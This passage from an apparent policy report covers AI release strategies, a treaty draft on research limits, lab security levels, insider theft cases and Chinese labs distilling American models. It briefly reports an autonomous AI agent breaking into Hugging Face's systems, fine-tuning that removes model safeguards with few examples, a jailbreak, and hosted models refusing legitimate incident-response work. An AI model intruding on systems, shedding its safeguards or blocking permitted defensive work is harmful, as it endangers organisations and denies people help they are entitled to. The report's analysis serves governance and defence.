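The November 2025 draft comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Berkeley group that works on risks from advanced AI. The draft aims to stop anyone from building superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people at every cognitive task, until they can do so safely. Under it, the United States and China would lead a coalition that bans training runs above 10^24 operations and requires approval for runs above 10^22.

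The research limits are meant to keep those thresholds useful. If methods improved threefold a year, a model that takes 10^24 operations today would take 10^22 in a little over four years, and developers could then train it without approval. An international body would therefore classify restricted research as either controlled, which governments would monitor, or prohibited. Member states would have to stop people from doing, funding, teaching or publishing prohibited research. Inspectors could interview researchers, track their job changes and place auditors inside some organisations.

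The treaty would close several of the gaps in the threefold case by covering private laboratories, American employees and published papers, and by applying in every member state. Scher and colleagues cite two existing tools for enforcing it in the United States: deemed-export rules and the Invention Secrecy Act, which lets the government forbid inventors to disclose the contents of a patent application. A general ban on publishing AI methods would still face the constitutional problems that the encryption cases raised.

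The main objection is that the draft would be hard to enforce. It would let people keep up to 16 H100s, or equivalent chips, outside monitored sites, but about half of the innovations in the study that Scher cites needed fewer than eight, so inspectors would often have to watch people instead of chips. That may be possible while only thousands or tens of thousands of people can do such research, but it would become much harder once AI systems could do it alone.

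Scher examined 28 ways to check compliance and expects whistleblowers and intelligence agencies to be most useful against secret projects. Laboratories could also register controlled research in advance and submit their results before publication. Registration would mainly prevent accidental violations, since someone planning to break the rules would not register. Scher guesses that a ban would cut frontier research to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level, and calls the figure speculative.

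Both papers acknowledge that governments could also abuse these powers to suppress legitimate research or political opponents. Scher and colleagues think that racing to build superintelligence carries a greater risk of authoritarian rule, but concede that governments do not yet have the political will for such a treaty. Saarinen, by contrast, opposes research controls. He wants powerful open models for mathematics and cryptography, compares the politics of closed American models to the US government's attempts to control encryption in the 1990s, and argues that open science should resist both corporate and government control.

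HAWK illustrates what would be lost under the treaty. Looking for flaws in a signature scheme would probably count as permitted research on a particular application, but a model as capable as Mythos Preview would very likely have been illegal to train. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, already took about four times the compute the treaty would allow.

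## Choosing between withholding, limited access and open release

A treaty like the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft would settle many release decisions in advance. Without one, a developer or regulator has to work out each time whether withholding a result still changes who can use it. If it does, they can delay the result, share it with selected partners, sell access to it or publish it.

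### Who would otherwise lack the result

Withholding a result delays only the people who have no other way to get it or something equally useful. The developer therefore needs to know who those people are, how long they would have to wait, and whether release would help attackers more than defenders.

Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, explain what determines whether publication helps attackers or defenders more. Attackers gain less if they could find the result themselves, or if they lack the skill and resources to use it. Defenders gain more if they did not already know about the problem, if a fix exists, and if they can easily get everyone to adopt it.

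Publication makes the most difference to people who are able to use a result but not to discover it, a group that Shevlane and Dafoe describe as being in a "Goldilocks zone". An insight mostly helps strong research teams that had nearly found it, code helps weaker teams, and model weights help people who could never afford the training run. The zone is small for a method that cuts training compute to a third, but it includes the rivals that chip controls target. The weights of a model that is good at hacking would help anyone who can rent suitable chips.

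In 2019 many AI researchers wanted to follow software security's practice for disclosing flaws, which Anthropic later used for HAWK. Shevlane and Dafoe explain that the practice works for software because programmers can often write a patch within weeks, the patch removes the flaw completely, and automatic updates deliver it. It also works because someone else would probably have found the flaw anyway.

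Publishing research can help defenders less in biology than in software. Nobody has a vaccine for HIV, for example, and a paper on making a virus that resists vaccines would give defenders little to work with. Shevlane and Dafoe thought AI research was also less favourable to defenders than software research, because AI misuse often exploits ordinary social habits. In one case, criminals used synthetic speech to imitate a chief executive on the telephone, and no software update can stop people recognising each other by voice. They tentatively concluded that publication would, on balance, make misuse worse in a significant fraction of AI cases.

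The models that worried governments most in 2026 attack software, where Shevlane and Dafoe expected defenders to do best. But Shevlane and Dafoe were considering the disclosure of one flaw at a time, and a model can find many. Someone has to check each flaw, fix it and install the patch, so defenders may have less of an advantage than the comparison with ordinary software flaws suggests.

Researchers often defend publication by saying that another group will soon publish the same thing. Shevlane and Dafoe argue that researchers should set this aside and ask what decision they would want the whole field to make. That is sensible for laboratories that could agree to hold back together. An American developer cannot bring Moonshot into such an agreement, so it has to take Moonshot's next release into account.

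### A model of who waits longest

*Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) models these questions mathematically. A laboratory has already trained a dual-use AI model, and a planner acting for society as a whole chooses a release policy. If the laboratory withholds the AI model, sophisticated attackers, such as state agencies, and defenders, such as software maintainers, will look for a substitute. Opportunistic attackers mostly act only when access is easy.

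The planner picks the policy r with the highest value of

W(r) = ∫₀^∞ e^(−ρt) [b_r(t) − H_r(t)] dt − I_r

In this equation, b_r(t) is the benefit the policy brings at time t, and H_r(t) is the expected harm. That harm includes opportunistic misuse and grows faster the further sophisticated attackers get ahead of defenders. The discount rate ρ makes later years count for less. I_r is a one-time expected loss from irreversible effects, such as the spread of weights that the developer cannot recall.

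Commey assumes that sophisticated attackers and defenders search independently for a substitute, each group with its own constant rate λ of finding one, so a group's average wait is 1/λ years. Commey also assumes that a substitute is either good enough or useless, and that sophisticated attackers can strip the safeguards from an open model. Under these assumptions, withholding gives sophisticated attackers more time with the capability than it gives defenders whenever the attackers find substitutes faster.

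Commey's illustrative rates for acquiring a substitute are 0.95 a year for sophisticated attackers and 0.70 for defenders, which means average waits of about 13 and 17 months. At a rate of λ, the chance that a group still has no substitute after t years is e^(−λt). After one year, that is 39% for the attackers and 50% for the defenders. Immediate release therefore raises the attackers' chance of having the capability one year later by 39 percentage points and the defenders' by 50.

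With rates of 0.2 for attackers and 1.5 for defenders, release would add 82 points for attackers and only 22 for defenders. In either case, opportunistic attackers with no other source would gain almost 100 points. The planner still has to estimate how much harm each group would do.

Commey also compared four policies in a more detailed version of the model, first with the illustrative values and then with thousands of other combinations.

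| Policy | Welfare score at the illustrative values | How often it was best | How often it was best with wider ranges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selected defenders first, open weights later | −1.067 | 31.3% | 23.7% |
| Open weights with default safeguards | −1.112 | 43.6% | 33.4% |
| Controlled access | −1.459 | 18.3% | 32.3% |
| Open weights with minimal restrictions | −1.955 | 6.8% | 10.6% |

Commey chose the ranges and nobody has measured the real values, so the percentages are not probabilities. With the narrowest ranges, controlled access came out best only 7.7% of the time. The model is more useful for showing which assumptions most affect a decision. The benefits of openness and the risks of central control mattered at least as much as the attackers' speed.

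Commey's model assumes that attackers and defenders search for substitutes independently, which fits 2026 poorly. When Moonshot publishes weights, both groups get a substitute on the same day. Attackers then find substitutes faster than defenders only to the extent that they can steal or distil a model, or can better afford to run an open one. Commey acknowledges leaving out such shared events.

### Whether restriction moves the risk elsewhere

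Gomes (2026) argues in *The Open-Weight Paradox* that restricting open weights may shift the risk elsewhere unless governments offer a supervised alternative. People who lose access may turn to unapproved tools or to suppliers outside Western rules. Restriction would also make poorer countries more dependent on foreign companies. Gomes cites a finding that only 30 countries host public cloud regions with the processors AI needs, so for many other countries, downloading a model is one of the few ways to run AI under their own control.

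In a survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders, 69% suspected or had evidence that employees were using banned AI tools, which shows that workplace bans are hard to enforce. But employees can choose from many chatbots, while an attacker who wants the strongest hacking model may have to wait until an open model matches it.

Gomes also points out that retraining can undermine the safeguards of closed models as well as open ones. Researchers did this to both kinds with as few as ten examples, for under $0.20 through OpenAI's API. Restricting weights would not prevent retraining through an API. Still, a company that sells retraining can inspect customers' data or stop offering the service, and it can do neither once people have the weights. Gomes would rather build checks into AI chips so that open models could spread under supervision, but that would do little about the chips people already own.

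The case for restricting a model is strongest when the likely attackers are opportunists with few other sources of help, and when defenders could not repair the harm. A developer that has been too cautious can release a model later, but it cannot take back weights it released too early. Delay can also do permanent damage, for example if a hospital suffers an attack that a better model would have helped it prevent. Restriction is therefore easier to justify for help with biological weapons, where defences are slow, than for finding software flaws that maintainers can patch.

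### When AI systems can repeat the work

AI systems that do research can shorten the time before someone rediscovers a withheld result. Other attacks on HAWK appeared within weeks of Anthropic's, but several groups were already near the answer, so the dates do not show how much time AI saved.

Suppose AI research tools doubled the attackers' rate in Commey's example from 0.95 to 1.9. Their average wait for a substitute would fall from about 13 months to about six, and the chance that they still lacked one after a year would fall from 39% to 15%. If the same tools also doubled the defenders' rate, the chance that defenders still lacked a substitute after a year would fall from 50% to 25%. Withholding would then provide less protection against attackers, though it would also hinder defenders less.

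AI should shorten the life of a secret most when a computer can check the result with little computation, as with an attack on a cipher or a flaw in code. A training method may still need a large test run, and AI cannot remove a shortage of chips. A rival also cannot use a laboratory's unreleased research model to repeat that laboratory's work. A developer that releases such a model may therefore shorten the life of many secrets besides its own.

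A decision to withhold can go out of date quickly. Commey recommends that developers say in advance what would make them reconsider, such as a new foreign open-weight model or a sharp fall in running costs.

### Embargoes and staged release

The mildest form of withholding is to publish later. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had begun placing a six-month embargo on papers it considered strategic. The laboratory can extend an embargo, or cancel it if a rival publishes first, but it cannot recall a paper after publishing it.

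In the worked example on chip controls, a rival's use of year-old methods accounted for five to seven months of its delay. A six-month embargo would therefore add about three months if the rival learned every new method from the embargoed papers. It would add less in practice, because methods also spread without papers.

Outsiders cannot easily tell whether an embargo protects the public or the company. Commey notes that a laboratory earns money by restricting access but does not bear all the losses of defenders left without access, so it may withhold more than society would want. Shevlane and Dafoe add that open research lets outsiders see what laboratories are working on and hold them to account. An embargo is easier to defend if the company names the danger and sets an end date.

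Staged release applies the same idea to a finished model. In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that wrote unusually fluent text, but withheld the larger versions because people might use them to mass-produce fake news and reviews. It called this an experiment in "responsible disclosure", a term from software security. Two master's students at Brown University then replicated GPT-2 and published their version to show that partial release was futile. OpenAI released the weights of the largest version 264 days after the announcement.

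Two capable students replicated GPT-2 while OpenAI was still delaying the full release. This did not show that every spammer could have done the same, but once the students had published their model, nobody else needed to replicate it. OpenAI could still have cancelled the last stage of its release, but by then that would have protected less. Software researchers who find a vulnerability typically wait about a month before disclosing it so that the maker can write a patch. GPT-2 had no equivalent patch, so the purpose of the extra months was less clear.

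### Vetted partners

Anthropic chose a narrower group for Claude Mythos Preview, the model that later broke HAWK. It announced the model in April 2026 and, because of the model's hacking ability, limited access to selected organisations through a programme called Project Glasswing. On June 2 Anthropic added roughly 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, according to TechTarget.

Because the weights stay with Anthropic, it can remove a partner or end the programme, but it cannot take back partners' knowledge of the flaws they have already found. Vetting also leaves out defenders nobody thought to invite, and attackers can choose the least protected target. Adding partners would improve coverage but create more accounts for thieves to steal.

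Early access protects people only once the partners have fixed something. Commey gives the probability that a typical partner finishes deploying its protection before sophisticated attackers find a substitute and before the public release:

P = μ / (μ + λ_S) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ_S)τ))

Here τ is the length of the window in years, λ_S is the attackers' rate and μ is the rate at which partners deploy protection. Commey's illustrative μ is 2.5 per year, so partners would take about five months on average to deploy protection.

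By November 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro roughly matched Mythos 5 on cyber tests. If Mythos 5 was at least as capable as Mythos Preview, the first partners had at most about seven months before anyone could download a similar model. With a seven-month head start and the illustrative rates, the probability of success, P, is about 63%. If partners took two years on average and attackers three months, even a year's head start would succeed only 11% of the time.

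Google used vetted access as a first stage. In September 2026, it gave Gemini 4 Argon to a small group of testers working on cyber defence, and it planned to admit its highest-paying subscribers once it was satisfied that the model was robust (Schenck, 2026, *Google pulls back the curtain to tease Gemini 4 Argon*). Releasing a model in stages lets a company fix problems before millions of people have access, but the defenders' head start ends when the wider launch begins.

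### Hosted access with safeguards

Most leading American models reach the public through hosted access. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) covers the usual layers of protection, including monitoring after launch, action against accounts and safeguards that run while the model answers. The developer can tighten any of these later or withdraw a whole model within hours, as Anthropic did in June. But people can get past safeguards, as the reported jailbreak of Fable 5 showed.

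Safeguards can also block defenders. In July 2026 an autonomous AI agent broke into parts of the production systems at Hugging Face, a model-hosting company. The company's staff had to reconstruct more than 17,000 recorded attacker events. According to Commey, they first tried leading models through commercial APIs, but the models refused requests that contained real attack commands. The staff finished the analysis by running GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, on their own machines, which also kept the sensitive evidence inside the company.

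Nobody ran a matched test, so it is unclear how often hosted models refuse such work or how much time Hugging Face lost. Still, it is fairly clear, as Hugging Face also concluded, that hosted models should keep their safeguards and that responders should have a vetted model ready to run locally in an emergency. A developer could also set up an emergency mode, with logs and a review afterwards, for responders it has already identified, since the mode would be useless if they had to apply for it during an attack.

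Withholding a model from customers does not make it safe to run inside the company. OpenAI's investigation found that the main cause of the break-in was an internal research model it had withheld, which was undergoing a cyber evaluation with reduced safeguards.

### Open weights

A developer that publishes a model's weights permanently gives up control of it. People can then adapt the model, keep their data private and go on using it whatever the developer later decides. DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1 in January 2025 under a licence with few restrictions, along with six smaller models that more people could run. American laboratories could not have kept R1 from anyone by withholding similar models of their own.

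Before releasing its open-weight gpt-oss models in 2025, OpenAI tested what they could do after being deliberately retrained for harm. This is a better test than checking whether the original model refuses dangerous requests, because a few dozen training examples can remove such refusals within minutes, according to an AISI finding cited by Gomes. Default safeguards may still deter casual users who do not retrain the model.

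Not everyone who can download a model can run it. Moonshot opened hosted access to Kimi K3 on July 16, 2026 and published the weights eleven days later, but it recommended at least 64 specialised chips to run them. A state agency could obtain that many, but a small hospital would struggle to. Renting chips narrows that gap, and some other open models are cheap to use. Using advertised prices, AISI estimated that a long simulated cyberattack would cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. These estimates exclude the costs of staff and of reaching a real target.

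Withholding a model protects little except its owner's business once an equally capable open model exists. Withholding matters more when the model is months ahead of any open one, and the choice then depends on whether defenders will use those months to prepare.

### Executive Order 14409

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on June 2, 2026. Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026) reported that an earlier draft had asked for 90 days of access to advanced models before publication, and that the administration dropped that request after companies complained. The final order asks for up to 30 days.

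The text, published as the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave agencies 60 days to create a classified test of AI models' cyber capabilities. The director of the National Security Agency decides which ones count as "covered frontier models". Developers can then volunteer to:

- ask whether a model they are building is covered;
- give the government access for up to 30 days before they release the model to other "trusted partners";
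- choose those partners together with the government.

The 30-day period therefore comes before vetted access, which may come before a public launch. The order does not authorise a mandatory licence for developing or publishing a model. It directs agencies to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get cybersecurity tools, including covered models where appropriate. This help could reach some of the defenders that private vetting leaves out.

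The administration began limiting releases before it had finished the framework. Ten days after the signing, the Commerce Department sent the letter that led Anthropic to shut down Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Later that month, two White House offices asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to government-approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) called this the first time the US government had asked an American company to restrict a model before launch.

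OpenAI agreed and began a limited preview on June 26. In a statement quoted by The National (2026), it called the arrangement a "short-term step" and said it expected broader availability within weeks. On July 8 Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad launch. By Commey's formula and illustrative rates, a typical partner with a 12-day window has only about an 8% chance of deploying its protection in time. The preview may have given officials time to test GPT-5.6, but it was probably too short for most defenders to put protections in place.

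The White House finished the framework in August and kept it private. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that it was unclear who would qualify as a trusted partner and whether foreign governments could. Officials had discussed open-source models, but no details emerged. The framework was still unpublished on October 13, according to *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026).

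Conner also wrote *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* for the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank. He argues that the June letter to Anthropic implicitly threatened every other developer. He accepts that a government may sometimes need to restrict a model, but wants Congress to require disclosure and court review. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation, also calls the system involuntary licensing in practice.

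That description fits the GPT-5.6 launch, since OpenAI waited for approval that no law required. But one launch under an unfinished framework does not show how the government now treats developers. Just Security argues that a mandatory system would need a basis in statute and that courts would quickly block one without it. If a developer complies with a request, however, there is no mandate for a court to block.

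Other government testing is better established. NIST reports that CAISI has completed more than 40 evaluations under agreements with developers, some on models that remain unreleased. In September, Trump and six AI companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026).

A preview is most valuable for an open-weight model, because a developer can fix a hosted model after launch. But the order relies on developers to volunteer, and Moonshot has little reason to show its weights to the US government before publishing them.

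## Keeping withheld weights and methods from leaking

A developer that withholds a model's weights or a training method still has to keep others from getting them. Spies and criminals may steal them, employees may take them to their next job, and rivals may train their own models on the answers the developer's model gives customers, which is called distillation. Better security makes theft harder, though the strictest measures would limit where researchers can travel and possibly where they live. Those measures do little to prevent distillation, because the developer sends out the answers itself.

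### Five levels of security

RAND has published two sets of security levels for AI developers, both based on the attacker a developer wants to stop. Nevo, Karpur and colleagues wrote the levels for model weights in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), and in July 2026 Brass-Gershovich and colleagues extended them to algorithmic insights. The table lists the attacker at each level and some of the measures that insights need beyond those for weights.

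| Level | Attacker | Resources for one operation | Added measures for insights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 | Software that detects intrusions; private AI models for internal tests |
| 2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 | Sharing sensitive research only with teams that need it; exit procedures for departing staff |
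| 3 | Criminal groups and insiders | Ten professionals, several months, up to $1 million; or an employee with access | Formal secrecy labels and compartments; monitoring for unusual staff behaviour; no personal devices |
| 4 | Leading state agencies on standard operations | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million | Networks cut off from the internet; shielded and soundproof rooms; strict travel rules |
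| 5 | The most capable states on their top priorities | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion | Security-cleared staff; no remote work; nobody in more than one top compartment |

Each level includes the measures of the levels below it. Weight security starts with ordinary precautions such as encryption and multi-factor authentication. From level 2 up, a company keeps its weights on servers, never on laptops. A company can choose different levels for weights and insights. It might choose level 4 for weights and level 2 for insights if it thinks thieves are more likely to want the weights. But it can't neglect the weights entirely, because they can reveal some of the methods used to make them.

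The RAND team based the insight levels mainly on expert judgement. In May 2025 it held a workshop in San Francisco with ten experts, and ten more took part remotely in their own time. The experts judged which attackers could carry out each type of attack and which defences would stop it. The researchers converted these yes-or-no answers to a five-point scale, looked for attacks that were too strong for the proposed defences, and adjusted the levels. The final list has 44 types of attack, six of them specific to insights.

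The levels are therefore informed estimates by a small group, and the study did not test them against real attacks. Even for level 5, RAND says only that someone "could plausibly" claim the system would stop most top-priority state operations. Outsiders also can't easily tell which level a laboratory has reached, because laboratories don't publish it. The speaker in *Security*, a talk about data centres and model weights from the research organisation FAR.AI, could only estimate it.

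### Why ideas need limits on people

A company can restrict which machines can access its weights, but a training method may be in code, on a slide, in a chat message and in several researchers' heads at once. To protect the method, the company has to limit what people know and whom they talk to.

The RAND team's main answer is to divide secret work into compartments so that few people know all of it. At level 2, a company does this informally by telling only the teams that need to know. At level 3, each compartment has a list of members and its own confidentiality agreement. By level 4, encryption separates the compartments, so a spy who gets a job in one team can't read another team's files. At level 5, the company also uses separate suppliers for different compartments, in case a foreign state has compromised one of the suppliers.

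Even if a company keeps its teams' secrets separate, a coding assistant with access to the whole codebase may accidentally reveal one team's secrets to another. At security level 4 and above, RAND would ban coding assistants that do not run locally.

The experts agreed that compartments were essential but disagreed about physical security. Some from ordinary cybersecurity doubted that soundproofing and shielded rooms were necessary or worth the money, while most from intelligence considered them essential against foreign states. The two groups knew about different attacks, which could explain the disagreement.

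They also disagreed about whether the strictest measures were worth the harm to research. Few disputed the harm itself. At level 4, staff would have to:

- report certain personal relationships;
- get publications reviewed and follow rules on social media;
- work remotely only from fixed, approved locations;
- take compulsory holidays, so that colleagues covering for them might notice anything odd.

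At level 5, staff could work on protected insights only at approved sites, which might include housing, and would have to follow the rules even during a serious breakdown. AI researchers often combine ideas from several areas, so a rule against belonging to two top compartments could slow the work a company most wants to protect. Requiring security clearance would probably also exclude many foreign researchers, although RAND would accept an equivalent check.

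Secure buildings and clearance systems can take years to set up, so a company has to start preparing before it knows which secrets it will have. It may also need government help with both. Level 5 is hard to justify for a method that rivals will soon find themselves, and some insights give a company an advantage for only a few weeks. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), a first attempt at a detailed standard for level 5, tries to limit the burden by designing its requirements around AI data centres and researchers' productivity.

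Companies can adopt the first two levels much more cheaply. RAND thinks that many leading developers may already have most of those measures and that an ordinary company could probably reach level 3. Level 3 is also the first designed to stop an insider, so a laboratory with a valuable method has good reason to reach it even if it never attempts the higher levels.

### When researchers change jobs

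Security measures can stop an employee from copying files, but an employee who leaves still remembers the work. The employer then has to rely on contracts and trade-secret law. In the United States, information is a trade secret if it is valuable because other people do not know it and its owner has taken reasonable steps to keep it secret. The owner can sue someone who takes or discloses it, and prosecutors can bring criminal charges. Access lists and confidentiality agreements make leaks less likely and also help prove that the company took reasonable steps to prevent them.

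The law lets methods spread in many ways. A rival may legally discover a method independently or work it out from a product it obtained lawfully. Employees may use their general skills and experience in a new job. Under the Defend Trade Secrets Act, a judge can't stop someone from taking a job merely because of what they know, and California, where several leading laboratories are based, does not enforce most agreements against working for a competitor. A researcher can therefore usually join a rival as long as she keeps her old employer's secrets. If she suggests a promising experiment there, her old employer may never find out, and would struggle to prove where she got the idea.

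In the best-known criminal case in AI, Google software engineer Linwei Ding copied confidential company files. He joined Google in 2019 and began uploading the files to a personal account in May 2022. They covered Google's AI chips and the software that combines thousands of chips into a supercomputer, according to Business Today's *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology for Chinese startup* (2026). While he was still at Google, a Chinese technology company offered him a senior job, and he then founded his own, Zhisuan. He downloaded the files to his computer in December 2023, shortly before resigning.

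In January 2026, a jury convicted Ding on seven counts of trade-secret theft and seven of economic espionage, which requires that the defendant intended or knew that the theft would benefit a foreign government. In August, Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the espionage convictions because he found too little evidence of either, Reuters reported in *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). He let the theft convictions stand but called the thefts "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*. The Wire China reported that prosecutors had offered no evidence that Ding passed the secrets to anyone.

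In September, Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison and ordered him to pay nearly $190,000 in restitution, according to Miller (2026), *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*. Ding is appealing his conviction.

In October the US government sanctioned Zhisuan and four entities connected with MiraclePlus, a Chinese investor in start-ups. China Money Network's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026) reported that Americans may no longer buy significant amounts of the five entities' shares or bonds. Officials imposed the sanctions under the Protecting American Intellectual Property Act, which covers foreigners who take part in or benefit from major thefts of American trade secrets. They did not need to prove the link to the Chinese state that prosecutors had failed to establish.

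Anthony Levandowski, an engineer, left Google's self-driving car project and later worked for Uber. He pleaded guilty to one of 33 counts of trade-secret theft and was sentenced in 2020 to 18 months in jail, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Uber Executive Sentenced To 18 Months In Jail*. President Trump pardoned him in January 2021.

Both men took files, which left evidence for investigators. Level 3 measures, such as software that flags or blocks unusual copying, are meant for this kind of insider. They might have caught Ding during the year or so he was uploading files, but not someone who memorised the main ideas. The sentences were also short compared with what a leading laboratory's methods might be worth to a competitor, so the law probably deters careless copying better than a well-paid move to a rival.

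### How distillation works

A company could reach level 5 and still teach its rivals a great deal by selling access to its models. In the simplest form of distillation, a rival trains its student model on the answers of a stronger teacher in four steps:

1. The rival prepares prompts that cover the skills it wants.
2. It sends them to the teacher and saves the answers, preferably with the reasoning behind them.
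3. It removes bad answers, for example by checking whether code runs.
4. It trains the student to produce the answers that remain.

Models write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For a prompt x and a teacher's answer with tokens y₁ to y_T, the fourth step adjusts the student's weights to reduce

L = −(1/T) Σ log p(y_t | x, y₁, …, y_(t−1))

Here p is the probability the student assigns to the teacher's next token, given the prompt and the answer so far. L is 0.69 if the student assigns each of the teacher's tokens a probability of 50%, and 0.11 if it assigns each 90%. After training on enough examples, the student tends to answer similar prompts as the teacher would.

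A company that distils its own model can also use the probabilities the teacher gave to the tokens it did not choose, which contain more information than the text. Outsiders usually get only the text, but they can have the teacher write practice tasks for the student or grade the student's attempts, which lets the student learn from rewards instead of by imitation.

Distillation, in which a rival trains a student model on a teacher model's answers, works best for skills that show up in those answers, such as writing code, using software tools or setting out a proof. It does not give the rival the teacher's weights or training method. The student needs enough knowledge and capacity to learn from the examples, and it may do badly on subjects the prompts did not cover. Imitation alone is unlikely to take the student far past the teacher, although further training might.

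Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) warns that illicitly distilled models are unlikely to keep the original model's safeguards. That is plausible, since a rival collecting useful answers has little reason to collect refusals. If the rival then publishes the distilled model's weights, anyone can use capabilities that the American developer offered only with safeguards.

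### The accusations against Chinese laboratories

In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, in breach of its terms and its ban on commercial access from China. It attributed over 13 million of the exchanges to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot, and over 150,000, or about 1% of the total, to DeepSeek, the most famous of the three.

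Anthropic said it had traced the accounts with high confidence, using internet addresses, technical records and, in some cases, information from other companies. It linked some of them to individual DeepSeek researchers. The exchanges focused mostly on reasoning, coding and using software tools. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax switched almost half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

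Michael Kratsios, the head of the White House science office, wrote a memorandum on foreign distillation in April 2026, according to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*. In July, the White House accused Moonshot of covertly distilling Claude Fable 5 to build Kimi K3, CyberScoop reported in *White House accuses Chinese company of distilling Anthropic’s Fable* (2026).

In their September advisory, the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) added Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI to the three companies Anthropic had named. The agencies concluded that the six had extracted billions of tokens since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. They called distillation the core of the companies' development strategy.

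In November the House Homeland Security Committee and the House's select committee on China published the results of a seven-month investigation. They reported that "much of the PRC's apparent progress" depended on capabilities extracted from American models, and that American firms were helping to supply training data for Chinese firms. Their investigation drew partly on the September advisory, so the two documents are not independent evidence.

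DeepSeek had denied an earlier version of the charge. During peer review of the R1 paper that Nature published in September 2025, the company's researchers told referees that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models. They accepted that R1's base model had probably been trained on some AI-written text from the public web, as most models are. They made these statements before Anthropic published its evidence and did not address it.

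### How much distillation explains

The evidence that Chinese companies collected outputs from American models on a large scale is fairly strong, at least for the three companies that Anthropic traced, but the evidence about how much they gained is weaker. The agencies inferred from the size and sophistication of the campaigns that distillation was central. The scale and effort show that the companies valued the data, but not how much it improved their models.

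The advisory lists GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek used to train R1 and V3, but OpenAI and Anthropic released them months after the original R1 came out in January 2025. The agencies may have meant later updates to the DeepSeek models. The advisory's list for Moonshot includes gpt-oss-20b, one of OpenAI's open-weight models, but using an open-weight model is much weaker evidence of wrongdoing than using fake accounts.

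The amount of data suggests that distillation supplemented ordinary training. If each of the 16 million exchanges produced 1,000 tokens, which is only a guess, the total would be 16 billion. DeepSeek trained V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens, about 900 times as many. A company still needs its own data, chips and engineers for ordinary training.

But post-training takes far less data. DeepSeek distilled R1 into six smaller models with about 800,000 examples. MiniMax's 13 million exchanges could therefore have made a large difference, and even DeepSeek's 150,000 could have helped with particular skills.

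Timing also limits what Moonshot could have learned from Fable 5. The model was available for three days in June and again from July 1, and Moonshot opened access to Kimi K3 on July 16. Unless it got access some other way, Moonshot had less than three weeks to collect Fable 5's answers and train on them. That is enough time to improve a nearly finished model but not to build such a large one from scratch. The agencies also list several older Claude models, which Moonshot could have used for longer.

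The best test would be to train the same model with and without the American models' answers and compare the results. The accused companies could run this test, but they have little reason to publish the results. For now, it seems likely that distillation shortened the Chinese laboratories' lag, especially in coding and tool use, but it probably does not account for most of their ability to build strong models.

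Anthropic argues that distillation strengthens the case for chip controls. It says that the Chinese laboratories still need advanced chips to distil on a large scale, and that people who cannot see the distillation wrongly take those laboratories' progress as proof that the controls have failed. Anthropic has an interest in this conclusion because it has long supported the controls and competes with the laboratories it accused. It is right that large-scale distillation needs advanced chips, but fine-tuning a student model takes much less compute than training one from scratch, so distillation weakens the controls even if it does not defeat them.

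### Technical defences and terms of use

A developer's simplest response is to close the accounts used for distillation, which its terms of use allow, but resellers can quickly open new ones. Anthropic found one network running more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixing distillation requests with those of unrelated customers.

Developers therefore look for patterns across accounts, such as thousands of similar prompts about one narrow skill. The agencies also recommend that companies share information, since a distiller can spread its requests over several providers so that none sees the whole campaign. Anthropic says it already shares technical indicators with other laboratories, cloud providers and the authorities.

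Another approach is to make the answers less useful for training. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) reports that in October 2026 Anthropic began preventing users from editing a conversation's history, to make the model's reasoning harder to extract. The agencies go further and advise companies to subtly alter their responses to suspected distillers. This could be risky, because a legitimate customer wrongly suspected of distillation would get worse answers without being told, and might use them in software or medical research.

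Courts offer only limited help. 虎嗅网 explains that American prosecutors have trouble reaching people abroad who break computer-fraud law, and that a company suing over trade secrets would struggle to link particular outputs to a rival's abilities. The company would also find it awkward to claim that an answer it sold to a customer was a secret. Breach of contract may be easier to prove, but the company would still have to enforce any judgment in China.

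Theft is also hard to distinguish from standard industry practice, as Fortune (2026) pointed out. American developers distil their own models, which they trained partly on other people's writing, often without asking. This does not excuse fake accounts, but it makes it hard to write a general rule against learning from someone else's output.

### The Entity List and the House bill

Another option is to add companies to the Entity List, the Commerce Department's list of foreign organisations that need a licence to receive specified American goods and technology. Zhou reported in mid-October that the government had not added any Chinese company to it over distillation.

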